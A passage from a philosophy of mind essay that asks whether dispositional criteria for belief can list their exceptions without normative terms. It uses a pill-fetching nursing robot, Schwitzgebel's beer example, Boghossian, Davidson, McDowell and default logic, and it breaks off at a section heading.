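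The same argument applies to belief. Suppose that a company instructs a language model, in every conversation, to play a medieval physician who thinks that bleeding cures fevers. The model will then always recommend bleeding for fevers to its users. A criterion on which a model believes what it "usually" or "frequently" says would attribute the physician's belief to it. The criterion would also be wrong about the model whose operator forbids it to name capital cities. A statistical hedge fails here for the same reason as Putnam's "normally".

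The analogy with pain is limited because pain is a conscious experience, and we can easily imagine it continuing without any outward effect. A dispositionalist can deny that belief is like this, and say that if *every* disposition has gone then so has the belief. But the model playing a part has not lost every disposition. Anyone with access to it can delete the instruction and run the same model again, whereas nobody can remove a spartan's upbringing. If the model then says that bleeding is useless against fevers, it was already disposed, while playing the part, to say so if the instruction were removed. The criterion only needs an exception for cases in which someone has told the system to play a part. "Told" and "play a part" are intentional terms, but neither term specifies what the system ought to think.

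Block suggests building such conditions into the description of the system by speaking of *capacities*. A machine might be intelligent but not disposed to act intelligently, because its programmers have made it believe that doing so is against its interests. It would still have the capacity. The two notions differ in form:

- a disposition links an input to an output (if input *i* occurs, the system produces output *o*);
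- a capacity also mentions the system's internal state (if the system is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, it produces output *o*).

Block says that in people these states include at least beliefs, desires and working input and output organs. "Unless the wheel has seized" becomes "if the wheel works", and "unless it wants to hide the pills" becomes "if it wants to be helpful". This rewording introduces no norm, but it doesn't remove the exceptions, because someone still has to specify the states. Gabor (2024) offers another substitute in *Deontic Intentionality*, on which someone who believes something is *prepared*, not merely disposed, to communicate it. A robot ordered to keep quiet could be prepared to give the answer without giving it. But being prepared partly involves having a purpose, so this substitute avoids normative vocabulary only if purposes can be described without it. Gabor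 tries to show that they can by explaining purposes in terms of what happens because of what.

### Blocked behaviour and changed minds

Schwitzgebel illustrates the exceptions with Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. Joe is stingy, so he neither offers any to a thirsty guest nor admits to having it. He might also keep quiet because an armed sociopath is threatening him, because speaking would set off a bomb, because he has blacked out, or because the guest is speaking a language he doesn't understand. In all these cases he still has the belief, and Schwitzgebel says the circumstances *excuse* his failure to show it. If Joe understands the question, is under no threat and sincerely denies having beer, nothing excuses the denial, and it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

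Some circumstances only partly excuse a mismatch between a person's dispositions and a belief. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but thinks that Budweiser isn't a type of beer, it may be unclear whether he believes there is beer in his fridge. Distraction and apparent mistakes in reasoning can also make it unclear what someone believes.

Schwitzgebel considers whether the full excuses have something in common, and the best candidate is that the failure stays contained. When the gunman leaves, Joe goes back to behaving like someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge, and even under threat he may be thinking about the beer. An unexcused denial suggests that he will depart from the stereotype in many other ways too. This is a prediction about how far a failure will spread, and it needs no normative words. But Schwitzgebel doubts that this test adds anything, because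 people already use "other things being equal" to set aside deviations that leave a generalisation basically accurate. He also thinks that when an observer has to judge how much a deviation matters, practised judgement works better than any explicit rules. Whether someone could list the excuses one by one is a separate problem.

These are all interference exceptions, and the normative-sounding words in them are mostly easy to replace. Schwitzgebel says that a situation can excuse someone by making the behaviour "prudentially inadvisable", but it would be enough to say that Joe thinks the behaviour would deprive him of something he wants more. The prediction about containment can replace "excuse". "Fault" is harder to replace, because a faulty wheel seems to be one that does not work as it is supposed to, but an engineer can at least describe this particular fault by saying that the wheel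 does not turn.

Now suppose that Joe's flatmate tells him she drank the last of the beer, and he stops offering it to guests. He no longer believes there is beer in the fridge, so nothing is blocking that belief. An evidence exception protects the claim that he believed it yesterday, not the claim that he believes it now. It does this by stopping his change of mind from counting as a sign that he never believed it.

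A criterion that applies to a system at a single moment, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standards do, does not need an exception for learning. But under such a criterion, a model that answered "Paris", "Lyon" and "Paris" to the same question within a minute might have three beliefs in succession, when it seems more natural to say that it has no settled belief. Schwitzgebel's stability condition avoids this result, but it needs the exception.

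The containment test does not identify cases of learning. Suppose a nurse tells one robot that the pills are in the cupboard, while another robot's stored record of their location is corrupted and now reads "cupboard". Both robots stop going to the second drawer, stop naming it when asked, and stop drawing conclusions from the pills' being there. Both changes are widespread and lasting. The obvious difference is that only the first robot had a *reason* to change. An evidence exception therefore seems to need a word such as "reason" or "evidence", whereas an interference exception can be stated in terms such as "the wheel does not turn".

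Text in a prompt can either interfere with a language model's answer or give the model evidence. "Say that the pills are in the cupboard" is an instruction and "the pills are in the cupboard" is testimony, but deleting either sentence may bring back the old answer, so a tester cannot tell interference from evidence by deletion alone. Asking the model to plan a route for fetching the pills would reveal more. A model that is only repeating a line may still send the robot to the second drawer, whereas one that has accepted the testimony should send it to the cupboard.

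### Whose reason is it?

"Unless there is reason to think otherwise" has two readings. On the *attributor reading*, an observer should conclude from the robot's behaviour that it believes the pills are in the second drawer, unless the observer has reason to think it does not. On the *system reading*, the robot will keep going to the second drawer unless *it* has reason to think the pills are elsewhere.

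Either sort of reason can exist without the other. If an engineer discovers a magnetic strip in the floor that pulls the robot to the second drawer whatever the cabinet contains, the engineer has reason to withdraw the attribution, but the robot has learned nothing about the pills. If a nurse sends the robot a message overnight, the robot has reason to change its mind, but an observer who hasn't seen the message has no reason to withdraw the attribution.

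The attributor reading has a precedent in law. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that contract is a *defeasible* concept. A student who has learned the conditions for a valid contract must still learn what can follow the word "unless", such as fraud or duress. Hart thought that talk of human action works similarly, and that we use it mainly to ascribe responsibility, much as a judge does in giving a verdict, rather than to describe what happened. Someone could say the same about "the robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer", which would then express a verdict that stands until somebody produces a defeater.

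*Ascriptivism* (Geach 1960) attacked views of this kind, which Geach found among Oxford philosophers who treated calling an act voluntary as ascribing it to someone. His objection relies on sentences in which a speaker uses the word without giving the verdict. For example, someone who says "if the robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer, it will ask for the key" attributes no belief to the robot. Yet "believes" must mean the same here as in a plain attribution, or nobody could combine the two sentences and infer that the robot will ask for the key. Hart later gave up the main claims of his article. Geach's objection shows that rules for attributing beliefs cannot be all there is to the meaning of "believes", but it doesn't rule out exceptions to those rules.

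Some readers of Wittgenstein took a middle position, on which groaning is a *criterion* of pain. The meaning of "pain" makes groaning good grounds for saying that someone is in pain, though further facts can defeat those grounds. This would make a rule about justified attribution part of the concept. John McDowell objected in 1982 that it is hard to see how such grounds could give us knowledge if they would be exactly the same when someone was only pretending. He suggested that a pretender merely *appears* to satisfy the criterion. The criterion then needs no exception for pretence, but an observer still has to tell real satisfaction from apparent satisfaction. Putnam's distinction between talking about pain and having it counts against both versions. Perhaps people could not have come to talk about pain as they do if nobody had ever winced or screamed, but that does not make such behaviour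 a condition for having pain.

Recent work on language models often uses hedges of the attributor kind. *Deflating Deflationism* recommends ascribing mentality "absent defeaters", because people would readily infer a mind behind the letters of a lifelong pen-pal and should not refuse the same inference just because the pen-pal is a machine. One possible defeater is failure to generalise, as when a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. A defeater can itself be defeated if something interfered with the performance. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning.

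*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) hedges in a similar way. It fitted simple statistical models to language models' choices between options with various attributes, then used the fitted models to predict which option each language model would choose in new cases and which attribute would drive the choice. If the patterns hold up in new cases, there is "at least a prima facie case" for treating the decisions as guided by belief-like priorities. "Prima facie" describes the strength of the observer's evidence, not anything the language model might learn.

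On the attributor reading, "reason" is normative because it concerns what an observer ought to conclude. But drawing any conclusion from evidence involves the same kind of norm. In Putnam's example, scientists infer from lines in the spectrum of sunlight that the sun contains cadmium, although nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to check that the lines indicate cadmium there too. They need to rule out the reasonable alternatives and can ignore the ridiculous ones. "Reasonable" is normative, but that doesn't make the claim that the sun contains cadmium normative.

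Someone who wants a criterion without normative vocabulary can therefore move this clause from the criterion to the instructions for applying it. Putnam treats a similar clause this way. He advises scientists not to postulate further relevant differences between two organisms if there is "no reason to suppose" that any exist, and he calls this advice a methodological directive, which does not change the meaning of "pain". An interpretationist cannot move the clause so easily, because on that view the standards for a good interpretation help determine what the system believes.

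### A norm in an "unless" clause

On the system reading, the reason is part of the description of how a believer behaves, and it cannot be moved into the instructions for testers. The reason may still seem harmless, because the criterion does not prescribe what the robot or anyone else should think.

In *What does intentional normativism require?*, Laurier explains why this defence is too quick. A judgement has normative *force* if its truth requires someone to have an obligation, permission or reason to do or think something. It has normative *subject-matter* if it involves a normative concept. "You ought to wash the dishes" has both. "If you ought to wash the dishes, you will miss the bus" has subject-matter but no force, because it can be true even if you have no obligation to wash anything.

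Like the sentence about the bus, "The robot will go to the second drawer unless there is reason for it to think that the pills are elsewhere" can be true when no such reason exists. It therefore lacks force, but it still contains the concept of a reason, and Laurier lists judgements of the form "there is reason for S to" do something among the basic normative ones. He complains that nearly everyone in the debate has looked only for force. On his account, normativism about belief requires only that the concept of belief *involve* a normative concept, either as a constituent or because belief cannot be fully explained without it. He does not claim to have shown that it does. Whether the robot's criterion needs a normative concept depends on whether some wording without one can allow the same exceptions.

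One option is "unless the robot *thinks* that there is reason to believe the pills are elsewhere". This keeps the word "reason", but only as part of what the robot thinks. Laurier sets such cases aside because they don't support the idea that believing is itself normative. If Ann believes that Bob ought to apologise, a description of her belief has to contain "ought", but only because of what the belief is about. The new clause, however, covers only robots that have thoughts about reasons. A simpler robot might change its mind on hearing the nurse without having any opinion about why it should.

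Another option is "unless an authority tells it otherwise". But as Laurier points out, to call someone a genuine authority is to say that people ought to do or think what that person says they ought to, so this wording reintroduces the norm. "Unless a source whose statements are usually true tells it otherwise" is better, because how often a source's statements are true is a non-normative fact about the source.

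### Evidence as probability

The last suggestion is a simple case of a general idea, that evidence against a proposition is whatever makes it less probable. Suppose that the probability that the pills are in the second drawer is 0.9, and that otherwise they are in the cupboard. The nurse says that they are in the cupboard. Let the probability that she would say this be 0.02 if the pills were in the drawer and 0.6 if they were in the cupboard. The probability that they are in the drawer, given her message, is then

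(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.23

The message lowers the probability that the pills are in the drawer from 0.9 to about 0.23, so it is evidence that they are not there. The calculation includes no claim about what anyone ought to believe. But it is difficult to say where the probabilities come from. They might be actual frequencies, such as how often the nurse is right, or the robot's own degrees of confidence before it heard the message.

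The table compares these two readings with two others. In one, evidence is anything that *causes* the robot to revise its belief, and in the other it is anything that *ought* to. "Yes" means the change counts as a response to evidence, so it does not count against the claim that the robot held the earlier belief.

| What changes the robot's answer | Any cause | Actual frequencies | The robot's own prior confidence | What ought to change it |
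|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable nurse says that the pills have moved | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Somebody types the question in capital letters | yes | no | only if it already linked capitals with moved pills | no |
| A fault corrupts its memory | yes | no | no | no |
| A nurse who is usually wrong, but for whom the hospital has vouched, says that the pills have moved | yes | no | yes | yes |

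The causal reading is too broad. Every loss of a belief has some cause, so no change would count as instability and the requirement that beliefs last would be empty. The frequency reading excludes the capital letters and the memory fault, but it is wrong about the second nurse. The robot has never had a chance to learn that she is unreliable, so changing its mind on her word does not suggest that it lacked a belief before. The frequency reading can also be too broad. If a squeaking trolley happened to coincide with moved pills, a robot that changed its answer at every squeak would count as responding to evidence, even if it had no idea of the connection.

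The robot's own prior confidence comes closest to the normative reading, but it has to be measured separately from what the robot does when it gets the message. A robot that always switches its answer when it sees capital letters was already disposed to switch, and if that disposition counted as prior confidence, this reading would be the same as the causal one. A tester can instead ask the robot what it considers relevant. If it denies that typing a question in capitals has any bearing on where the pills are, but changes its answer when someone types in capitals, the change does not fit its own view of what is relevant. If it says beforehand that a nurse's message would make it doubt the second drawer, and then doubts the second drawer when the message comes, the change does fit. The comparison relies on intentional vocabulary, since it uses the robot's opinions about what is relevant, but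 not on the tester's opinion of how good those opinions are.

The obvious objection is that beliefs should respond to *good* evidence. A robot might sincerely hold that capital letters are a sign that pills have been moved, and it would pass the test by changing its mind whenever a visitor typed in capitals. Part of this objection is easy to answer, because a criterion for belief does not have to exclude bad believers. Ryle was surely right that people can believe things stupidly or fanatically. Someone can also hold that a state must in fact respond to evidence to be a belief, without holding that believers *ought* to respond to it.

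The rest of the objection is harder to answer. A robot might treat everything as relevant to the location of the pills, including the weather, the colour of a visitor's coat and the number of letters in the last word it heard. Each change of answer would fit its prior opinions, so the robot would never count as unstable. Yet it is doubtful that it would have any beliefs *about the pills*, because its answers would have so little to do with them. A defender of the non-normative reading can require some minimum connection between the robot's opinions and the evidence that believers usually respond to, or that correlates with where pills really are. Normativists about belief will reply that nobody could say which connections matter, or how many are enough, without relying on a view about what a believer ought to take into account.

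## Can the exceptions be listed one by one?

A defender of the non-normative reading could avoid the dispute over good evidence by listing the exceptions one by one. Such a list ("unless A or B or C") is a *disjunctive specification*. If every entry describes a plain fact about the robot, the ward or the message, the list contains no normative vocabulary, and "unless there is reason to think otherwise" is just shorthand for it.

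### The list for one answer

Take the robot's disposition to say "in the second drawer" when someone asks where the pills are. A first attempt at the list might be that it gives this answer unless:

- its speaker is broken;
- a nurse has told it to keep the location from the person asking;
- it is joking;
- somebody has reported that the pills are now elsewhere.

The first three entries are interference exceptions and the fourth is an evidence exception. All but the first have exceptions of their own. A robot with orders not to tell visitors will still answer a visitor who turns out to be the new ward doctor. A robot that is joking with a patient will give a straight answer if the patient collapses. The entry about reports is the hardest to complete. Suppose that the robot learns the following facts, one after another:

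| The robot learns that | Its answer |
|---|---|
| (nothing new) | "second drawer" |
| a visitor says that the pills are now in the cupboard | "cupboard" |
| the visitor is a known liar | "second drawer" |
| a porter says he saw the visitor put them in the cupboard | "cupboard" |
| the porter was in another building at the time | "second drawer" |

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith use a moral example with the same structure in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). We learn that somebody broke a promise and think the action was wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and think it was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and think it was wrong again. In both examples, a further fact can always reverse the verdict, so the table need not have a last row.

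Suppose a tester stops at twenty considerations anyway. If each can hold or not independently of the others, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a complete criterion has to give the right answer for every one. Checking them all at one per second would take about twelve days. With thirty considerations, there are 1,073,741,824 combinations, and checking them would take about thirty-four years.

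Some exceptions are much easier to handle than these numbers suggest. A robot with a broken speaker says nothing, whatever else it has learned, so the first entry on the list settles the robot's answer in 524,288 of the million combinations. "The visitor is a known liar" doesn't settle any by itself, because its effect on the answer depends on whether the visitor has said anything about the pills, whether anyone has confirmed it, and whether that person was in a position to know. The list becomes unmanageable when considerations interact like this.

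### Magpies and currawongs

The tester's decision to stop at twenty was arbitrary, and there is an argument that any stopping point would be. Boghossian gave it in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), as an objection to one kind of theory about what mental symbols mean. On this kind of theory, a person's mental symbol for magpies means *magpie* because, in optimal conditions, the person is disposed to apply it only to magpies. Optimal conditions are ones in which the person cannot make a mistake. The theory has to describe these conditions without words such as "means" or "believes", because it is supposed to explain meaning and belief in other terms.

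Boghossian's objection starts from the fact that what someone concludes from an observation depends on what else they believe. With suitable background beliefs, almost any observation can lead to almost any conclusion. Neil might see a currawong and mistake it for a magpie because he believes that magpies look like that, or because he believes that there are no other kinds of bird nearby. He might also believe that the Pope is always right and that the Pope has called this bird a magpie. Optimal conditions must exclude all of these sets of background beliefs, and there seems to be no end to them.

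The argument also applies to the robot's response to a report. A nurse's message that the pills are in the cupboard will not change the robot's answer if it believes that "the cupboard" is this ward's name for the second drawer, that she is talking about another patient's pills, or that the hospital is running a drill in which the staff give false locations. It is easy to think of more examples, and each is another exception to "unless somebody has reported that the pills are now elsewhere".

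The two complaints are that the list is open-ended and that the obvious way to close it is circular. A theorist could exclude all the interfering beliefs by adding "and the thinker has no background beliefs that would lead to a mistake", but this uses the word "beliefs". To replace that word, the theorist would need a non-intentional account of what it is to have a belief with a particular content, which is what the theory was supposed to provide. Gabor describes a circle of intentional notions, such as meaning, belief and following a rule, in which it is hard to define any one without using others. Boghossian objects that a dispositional theory could finish its list only if somebody had already defined one of these notions in non-intentional terms.

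Neither complaint is about norms. Boghossian separately discusses Saul Kripke's objection that what speakers mean determines what they *ought* to say, not what they will say, but he is much less confident about it. He thinks it conceivable that a theory could meet this objection by describing how a person would respond if their cognitive mechanisms were working properly, provided that this state could be described without circularity. In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian (2003) does argue that statements about what people believe are normative, but for a different reason. He holds that to understand what it is for Ebenezer to believe that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest, one must understand that Ebenezer *ought* to believe it only if Mallory did. This argument would be equally good if the exceptions were few and easy to list.

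The charge of circularity is therefore not serious for someone who only wants to reword the robot's criterion, because a rewording may mention the robot's other beliefs. The clause "unless the robot's other beliefs, together with what it has heard, lead it to change its answer" could then replace the whole list of evidence exceptions. It is general and contains no normative word.

The problem is the word "lead". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* explains a related problem about action, using Donald Davidson's example of two climbers on one rope. One climber wants to be rid of the other and believes that jiggling the rope would do it. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his hands shake, the rope jiggles and the other climber falls. His belief and desire caused the movement and would have been reasons for it, but he did not jiggle the rope intentionally, because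 they caused the movement in the wrong way. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way.

Something similar could happen to the robot. Suppose it believes that nurses' messages are important and therefore stores them in full. A very long message overflows its memory and changes the record of where the pills are to "cupboard". One of its beliefs, together with what it heard, has led it to change its answer, but the change is a fault. A tester can usually detect such a fault by comparing the change with what the robot itself considers relevant, because the robot does not think that the length of a message affects where the pills are. The comparison fails only if the long message also happens to say that the pills are in the cupboard, because the new answer then fits the robot's opinions by accident. The tester could detect the accident by sending an equally long message about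 the weather, so the problem looks manageable in practice, though the test does not define "the right way".

Boghossian's argument also has a direct opponent in Alexander Miller. In a joint paper with Weir, he separates the charges of circularity and open-endedness from a third charge, about certification, and argues that all three fail. He concludes that we have to judge theories based on optimal conditions case by case. A short description can exclude an unlimited number of things. "The room is empty" excludes every kind of furniture without naming any. An engineer could likewise exclude every interfering belief by describing a newly built robot with nothing in its memory, but that robot would also lack the beliefs it needs to understand the question. A useful description has to keep those beliefs and exclude the interfering ones, and it is hard to see how to sort them without saying what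 they are about.

### Can anyone write down the rules of good reasoning?

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson described an attempt to define a belief entirely by behaviour. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he makes the sound "Yes" whenever somebody makes the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" This shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, makes the sound intentionally and is responding to what the question means. If we add these conditions, we find that he must also have noticed the question. Davidson thought that however many conditions we added, we would always need another one that was "mental in character".

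Like the additions Chisholm needed for Jones and his aunt, these conditions are mental but not normative. Davidson himself said that the example provides hints at best, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he still needs to explain what prevents us from stating all of the caveats. Without an explanation, an opponent can offer a very detailed definition and challenge him to find a counterexample.

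Davidson's answer depends on the role of rationality in attributing beliefs. An interpreter who learns something new about a person may have to adjust the whole set of beliefs and desires attributed to them so that the person still makes sense, and a "constitutive ideal of rationality" guides every adjustment. Davidson also distinguishes two kinds of rough generalisation. We can make a *homonomic* generalisation more and more exact by adding conditions in the same vocabulary, as happens within physics. A *heteronomic* generalisation may have an exact law behind it, but we can state that law only in a different vocabulary. He thinks generalisations connecting belief with behaviour are heteronomic. On this view, the exact laws behind the robot's answer are about currents and circuits, and adding more exceptions about liars and porters will never turn "it says where it believes the pills are"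 into one of those laws.

John McDowell defended a stronger claim, first about virtue and later about rationality, which philosophers call *uncodifiability*. It is the claim that no set of rules captures what a person of good judgement can see to be right or reasonable in each new case. Applied to evidence exceptions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a new fact defeats a report depends on what it is rational to conclude from everything the robot has learned.
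2. No finite set of rules in non-normative words settles what it is rational to conclude in every situation.
3. A complete list of evidence exceptions in non-normative words would be such a set of rules.
4. Therefore nobody can complete the list.

The second premise rests largely on experience. For any proposed rule, such as "ignore known liars", a critic can describe a situation where following it would be silly. This is good evidence that short rules fail, but weaker evidence that long ones do, which few people have tried to write.

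The first premise is more doubtful when the subject is belief, because a robot that trusts liars still has beliefs about the pills. Any particular robot's program and the contents of its memory also give a finite description of how it will respond. Together with the robot's circumstances, they determine its answer in each of the million combinations, and the description does not include the word "ought".

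But this description is a criterion for only one robot. Another robot with a different program can also believe that the pills are in the second drawer, and so can a nurse, who has no program to print out. Their responses to liars and porters will differ in detail. A general criterion has to pick out what makes them all count as responses to evidence, while excluding memory faults and sensitivity to capital letters. A defender of uncodifiability can therefore give up the claim about perfect rationality and still ask what the responses have in common.

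### What the cases have in common

Some philosophers think that the actions to which a moral word correctly applies have no non-moral feature in common. Tsu (2012) explains this *shapeless thesis* in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. On this view, wrong actions include lies, thefts and killings, and they share only their wrongness. Uncodifiability implies shapelessness, because if wrong actions shared a non-moral feature, somebody could write a rule that mentioned it.

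McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare reasons with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no notion of purpose, so a physicist who knew nothing of purposes would see no point in grouping them together. The facts that defeat a report about the pills may be similar: the visitor is a liar, the porter was elsewhere, the camera's clock is an hour slow, and the label on the cupboard is last week's. Each is a plain fact, but they don't obviously share anything that would lead someone to list them together, except that each is a reason to doubt what the robot has heard.

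Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be a pattern. People learn a word such as "game" from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to games they have never come across. The best explanation is that they have picked up on something the games share. This may be that every game has at least one of three features, even though none of the three is present in all games. Tsu points out that this "disjunctive" pattern is different from the trivial one of being chess or tennis or poker and so on for every game, which would not help anyone recognize a new game.

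Some arithmetic supports them. Twenty considerations, each present or absent, give 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to fill in the robot's table with "second drawer" or "some other answer" for each combination. For nearly all of these tables, no rule that produces the table is much shorter than the table itself. It would be an astonishing coincidence if someone who had seen a few hundred combinations got new ones right when there was no regularity to learn.

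Tsu collects several replies. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern has to be fairly simple for people to learn it, yet nobody has managed to state one for "game". This is not very convincing, since children learn the grammar of their language long before linguists can write it down. Another reply cites Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people recognised robins as birds faster than they recognised penguins. Rosch's explanation is that people learn the features of typical examples, which other examples may lack. But a psychologist can measure how close something is to a typical example without making a normative judgement, so Rosch's result is stronger evidence against a checklist of shared features than against a pattern of any kind.

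The most important reply, which follows McDowell, is that a pattern may exist, but only for people with certain interests and concerns, who would have to use the normative word to describe it. Tsu gives the example of a grown man in colourful costume who dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer may recognise filial piety, whereas an outsider could watch many such performances, notice everything they have in common and still have no idea why they are pious. Similarly, people who learn to respond to reports may be tracking whether a fact is *a reason to doubt the report*. They would then have learned a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith require, but one that cannot be stated in non-normative words.

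It is hard to believe that there is no way to state it. The hospital could collect ten thousand messages, ask its nurses which of them are good reasons to think that pills have moved, and train a neural network on their answers until it sorts new messages as the nurses would. The network only does arithmetic on text, so its weights would be a finite, non-normative description of a pattern that fits the nurses' judgements. In this sense, Jackson, Pettit and Smith would be right.

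The success would be less complete than it looks, because the engineers found the pattern by asking people to judge reasons. If two such networks classified a strange new message differently, nothing in their weights would show which was wrong. The hospital could let the majority of nurses decide, but majorities can be wrong too. Boghossian makes this point against the view that a word applies correctly to whatever the community would apply it to. If a cow on a dark night looks enough like a horse to deceive one person, it can also deceive seventeen thousand similar people. The network would also learn the mistakes the nurses share.

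Shared mistakes are less of a problem for a criterion for belief than for a theory of meaning or morality, since nurses who are mistaken about the evidence are still believers. It might therefore be enough to say "unless the robot has received a message of a kind that most nurses would treat as showing that the pills have moved". This describes what nurses do and contains no normative word. But it works only for systems that respond to evidence roughly as nurses do, and it would misjudge a robot that knew more about the ward than they did.

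McNaughton and Rawling would say that even complete success here leaves the main question about reasons open. In their view, the fact that something is a reason is not a descriptive fact, even if all reasons fit a descriptive pattern. They may be right, but anyone who only wants to reword the criterion needs the pattern and doesn't have to answer their question.

### Infinite lists

If no finite list is complete, a theorist can appeal to an infinite one, "unless D₁ or D₂ or D₃ ...", which includes every circumstance in which the robot would rightly stop saying "second drawer". Such a disjunction could well be true. Even Davidson allows that there may be a purely physical description that fits exactly the events of some mental kind, although writing it out might require a "lengthy and uninstructive alternation" (that is, a disjunction). But he argues that if we stumbled on a description that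 fitted every case so far, we would not be justified in expecting it to fit the next one exactly.

A tester using the infinite list would face a more practical problem. If the robot stops saying "second drawer" because of D₄₇, the tester will eventually reach that entry and can excuse the change. If the robot has changed its answer for no good reason, no entry applies, but the tester can never establish that, because there are always more entries to check.

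Nobody could learn the list from examples either. A learner sees only finitely many entries, and these fit infinitely many lists that continue differently. To continue the list correctly, the learner needs some idea of why the entries belong on it. Knowing that they are all reasons to think that the pills have moved would be enough, but then the learner still relies on the word "reason", which the list was meant to replace. And if the theorist may add any entry at all, the criterion risks becoming empty.

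### Rules about what defeats what

*Default logic* offers a better way to shorten the list. AI researchers began developing this family of formal systems around 1980 for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. "Birds fly" is a default. Someone who hears only that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but must withdraw the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu describes how John Horty uses defaults to explain our grasp of concepts. On this view, understanding "bird" means knowing the defaults about birds and when something defeats them, which does not require any feature that all birds share.

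For the robot, the default is that it says "second drawer". Instead of a table of combinations, a tester writes down which considerations defeat which, and adds one general rule: *a consideration stands if and only if nothing that defeats it stands*. The visitor's report defeats the default answer, the visitor's being a known liar defeats the report, the porter's confirmation defeats the doubt about the liar, and the porter's absence defeats the confirmation. The tester then works backwards from the end of the chain:

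- Nothing defeats the porter's absence, so it stands.
- The porter's confirmation therefore falls.
- The doubt about the visitor therefore stands.
- The visitor's report therefore falls.
- The default answer, "second drawer", therefore stands.

This agrees with the last row of the robot's table, and removing the last fact gives the row above it. Twenty considerations form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so the tester has to decide at most 380 times whether one consideration defeats another, instead of filling in 1,048,576 rows. When somebody thinks of a new consideration, the tester adds it and leaves the rest unchanged. The rule also explains how a finite learner can deal with an endless list.

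The rule has some limits. Two unreliable witnesses may together defeat something that neither could defeat alone, so the tester may also have to consider the joint effects of pairs of considerations. That adds as many as 190 × 18 = 3,420 further decisions, and if any group of considerations could have its own joint effect, the number of decisions would explode again. The rule by itself also does not settle which accusation stands when two nurses each accuse the other of lying. This may not matter much for a criterion of belief, because a robot in that position may well have no settled belief.

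A more serious limit is that the rule takes the relation "defeats" as given. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to accept the opposite conclusion, as when a camera shows the pills still in the second drawer. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the evidence and the conclusion. In Pollock's standard example, a thing looks red, but you learn that red lights are shining on it. It may still be red, but its looking red no longer supports that conclusion. The news that the visitor is a liar is also an undercutting defeater, since it is no evidence about where the pills are. Both definitions use the word "reason", which is normative. The recursive rule therefore reduces a million normative judgements to a few hundred, but does not show how to eliminate the rest.

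Could the few hundred judgements be replaced too? Probability gives a natural definition of undercutting. The visitor's being a liar undercuts the report if, once we know that the visitor is a liar, the report makes no difference to how likely it is that the pills have moved:

P(moved | report and liar) = P(moved | liar)

This contains no normative word, but the difficulty about whose probabilities these are remains. It also does not shorten the list by itself. Specifying the probability of every combination of twenty yes-or-no facts takes 1,048,575 independent numbers, one fewer than the number of combinations because the probabilities must add up to one. The number needed becomes manageable only if many of the facts are unrelated to one another, and the tester then has to say which.

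The tester could instead read "defeats" psychologically, so that one consideration defeats another *for the robot* if learning the first in fact stops the second from affecting its answer. The diagram of what defeats what then describes the robot's own habits of thought. Two robots with different diagrams can both have beliefs, which is the right result. But if a robot ignored every report typed in capital letters, its diagram would include capitals as a defeater, whether it regarded capitals as a sign of unreliability or merely had a faulty text reader. To tell these cases apart, the tester again has to ask what the robot itself takes to be relevant.

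### Faults, motives and evidence

Faults can be listed, at least for a particular machine. The nursing robot has a finite number of parts, its engineers know which ones it needs to speak, and a broken speaker has the same effect no matter who has been lying about the pills. Engineers could write a different list for a language model, which has no speaker. Motives for hiding or misstating a belief cannot be listed, because people and robots can have any number of them. But they do not need to be, because "unless it thinks that answering would keep it from something it wants more" covers most of them in intentional words. Evidence exceptions are the difficult kind because they interact, they have no natural end, and the only rule that summarizes them satisfactorily depends on the relation of defeating.

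An unfinished list of exceptions does not by itself show that belief is normative. Schwitzgebel points out that ordinary generalisations about traffic and rivers have such lists too. Traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows down at about five o'clock on weekdays, unless it is a holiday, a foreign power is attacking the city or a freak snowstorm has made the roads impassable. A river wears away the outer bank of a bend, unless it is frozen or somebody has set up a powerful fan to keep the water off the bank. We cannot complete either list, yet we do not think that rivers are subject to norms.

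An unfinished list is also different from vagueness. "Bald" is vague, although it hardly needs a list of exceptions. The answers in the robot's table are all definite, even though the table has no last row. Some cases of belief are vague too, as when someone has half forgotten where the pills are, but making "believes" perfectly precise would not show a tester which new facts defeat a visitor's report.

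Belief differs from traffic in that we don't yet have an adequate description of what its exceptions have in common. The traffic exceptions all keep commuters off the freeway, and the river exceptions all stop moving water from wearing away the bank. These descriptions let us recognise a new exception when we meet one, even though the lists are unfinished. The length of the evidence list therefore gives a normativist no more support than the length of the traffic list would. The best description so far of the evidence exceptions is "whatever changes the robot's answer in a way that fits its own view of what is relevant", which still excuses the robot that treats everything, even the weather, as a sign of where the pills are. A good argument for keeping the word "reason" would have to show that no description of what the exceptions do, in causal, statistical or intentional terms, can exclude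 that robot and still include ordinary believers who are merely bad at weighing evidence.

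## Can a functional definition do without the clause?

Functionalists offer a causal description of belief that could replace the unfinished list of exceptions. They define belief and other mental states together, by their places in a network of causes. The logical device they use comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who invented it in the 1920s to restate scientific theories. David Lewis later turned it into a method for defining words for mental states.

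### A detective story

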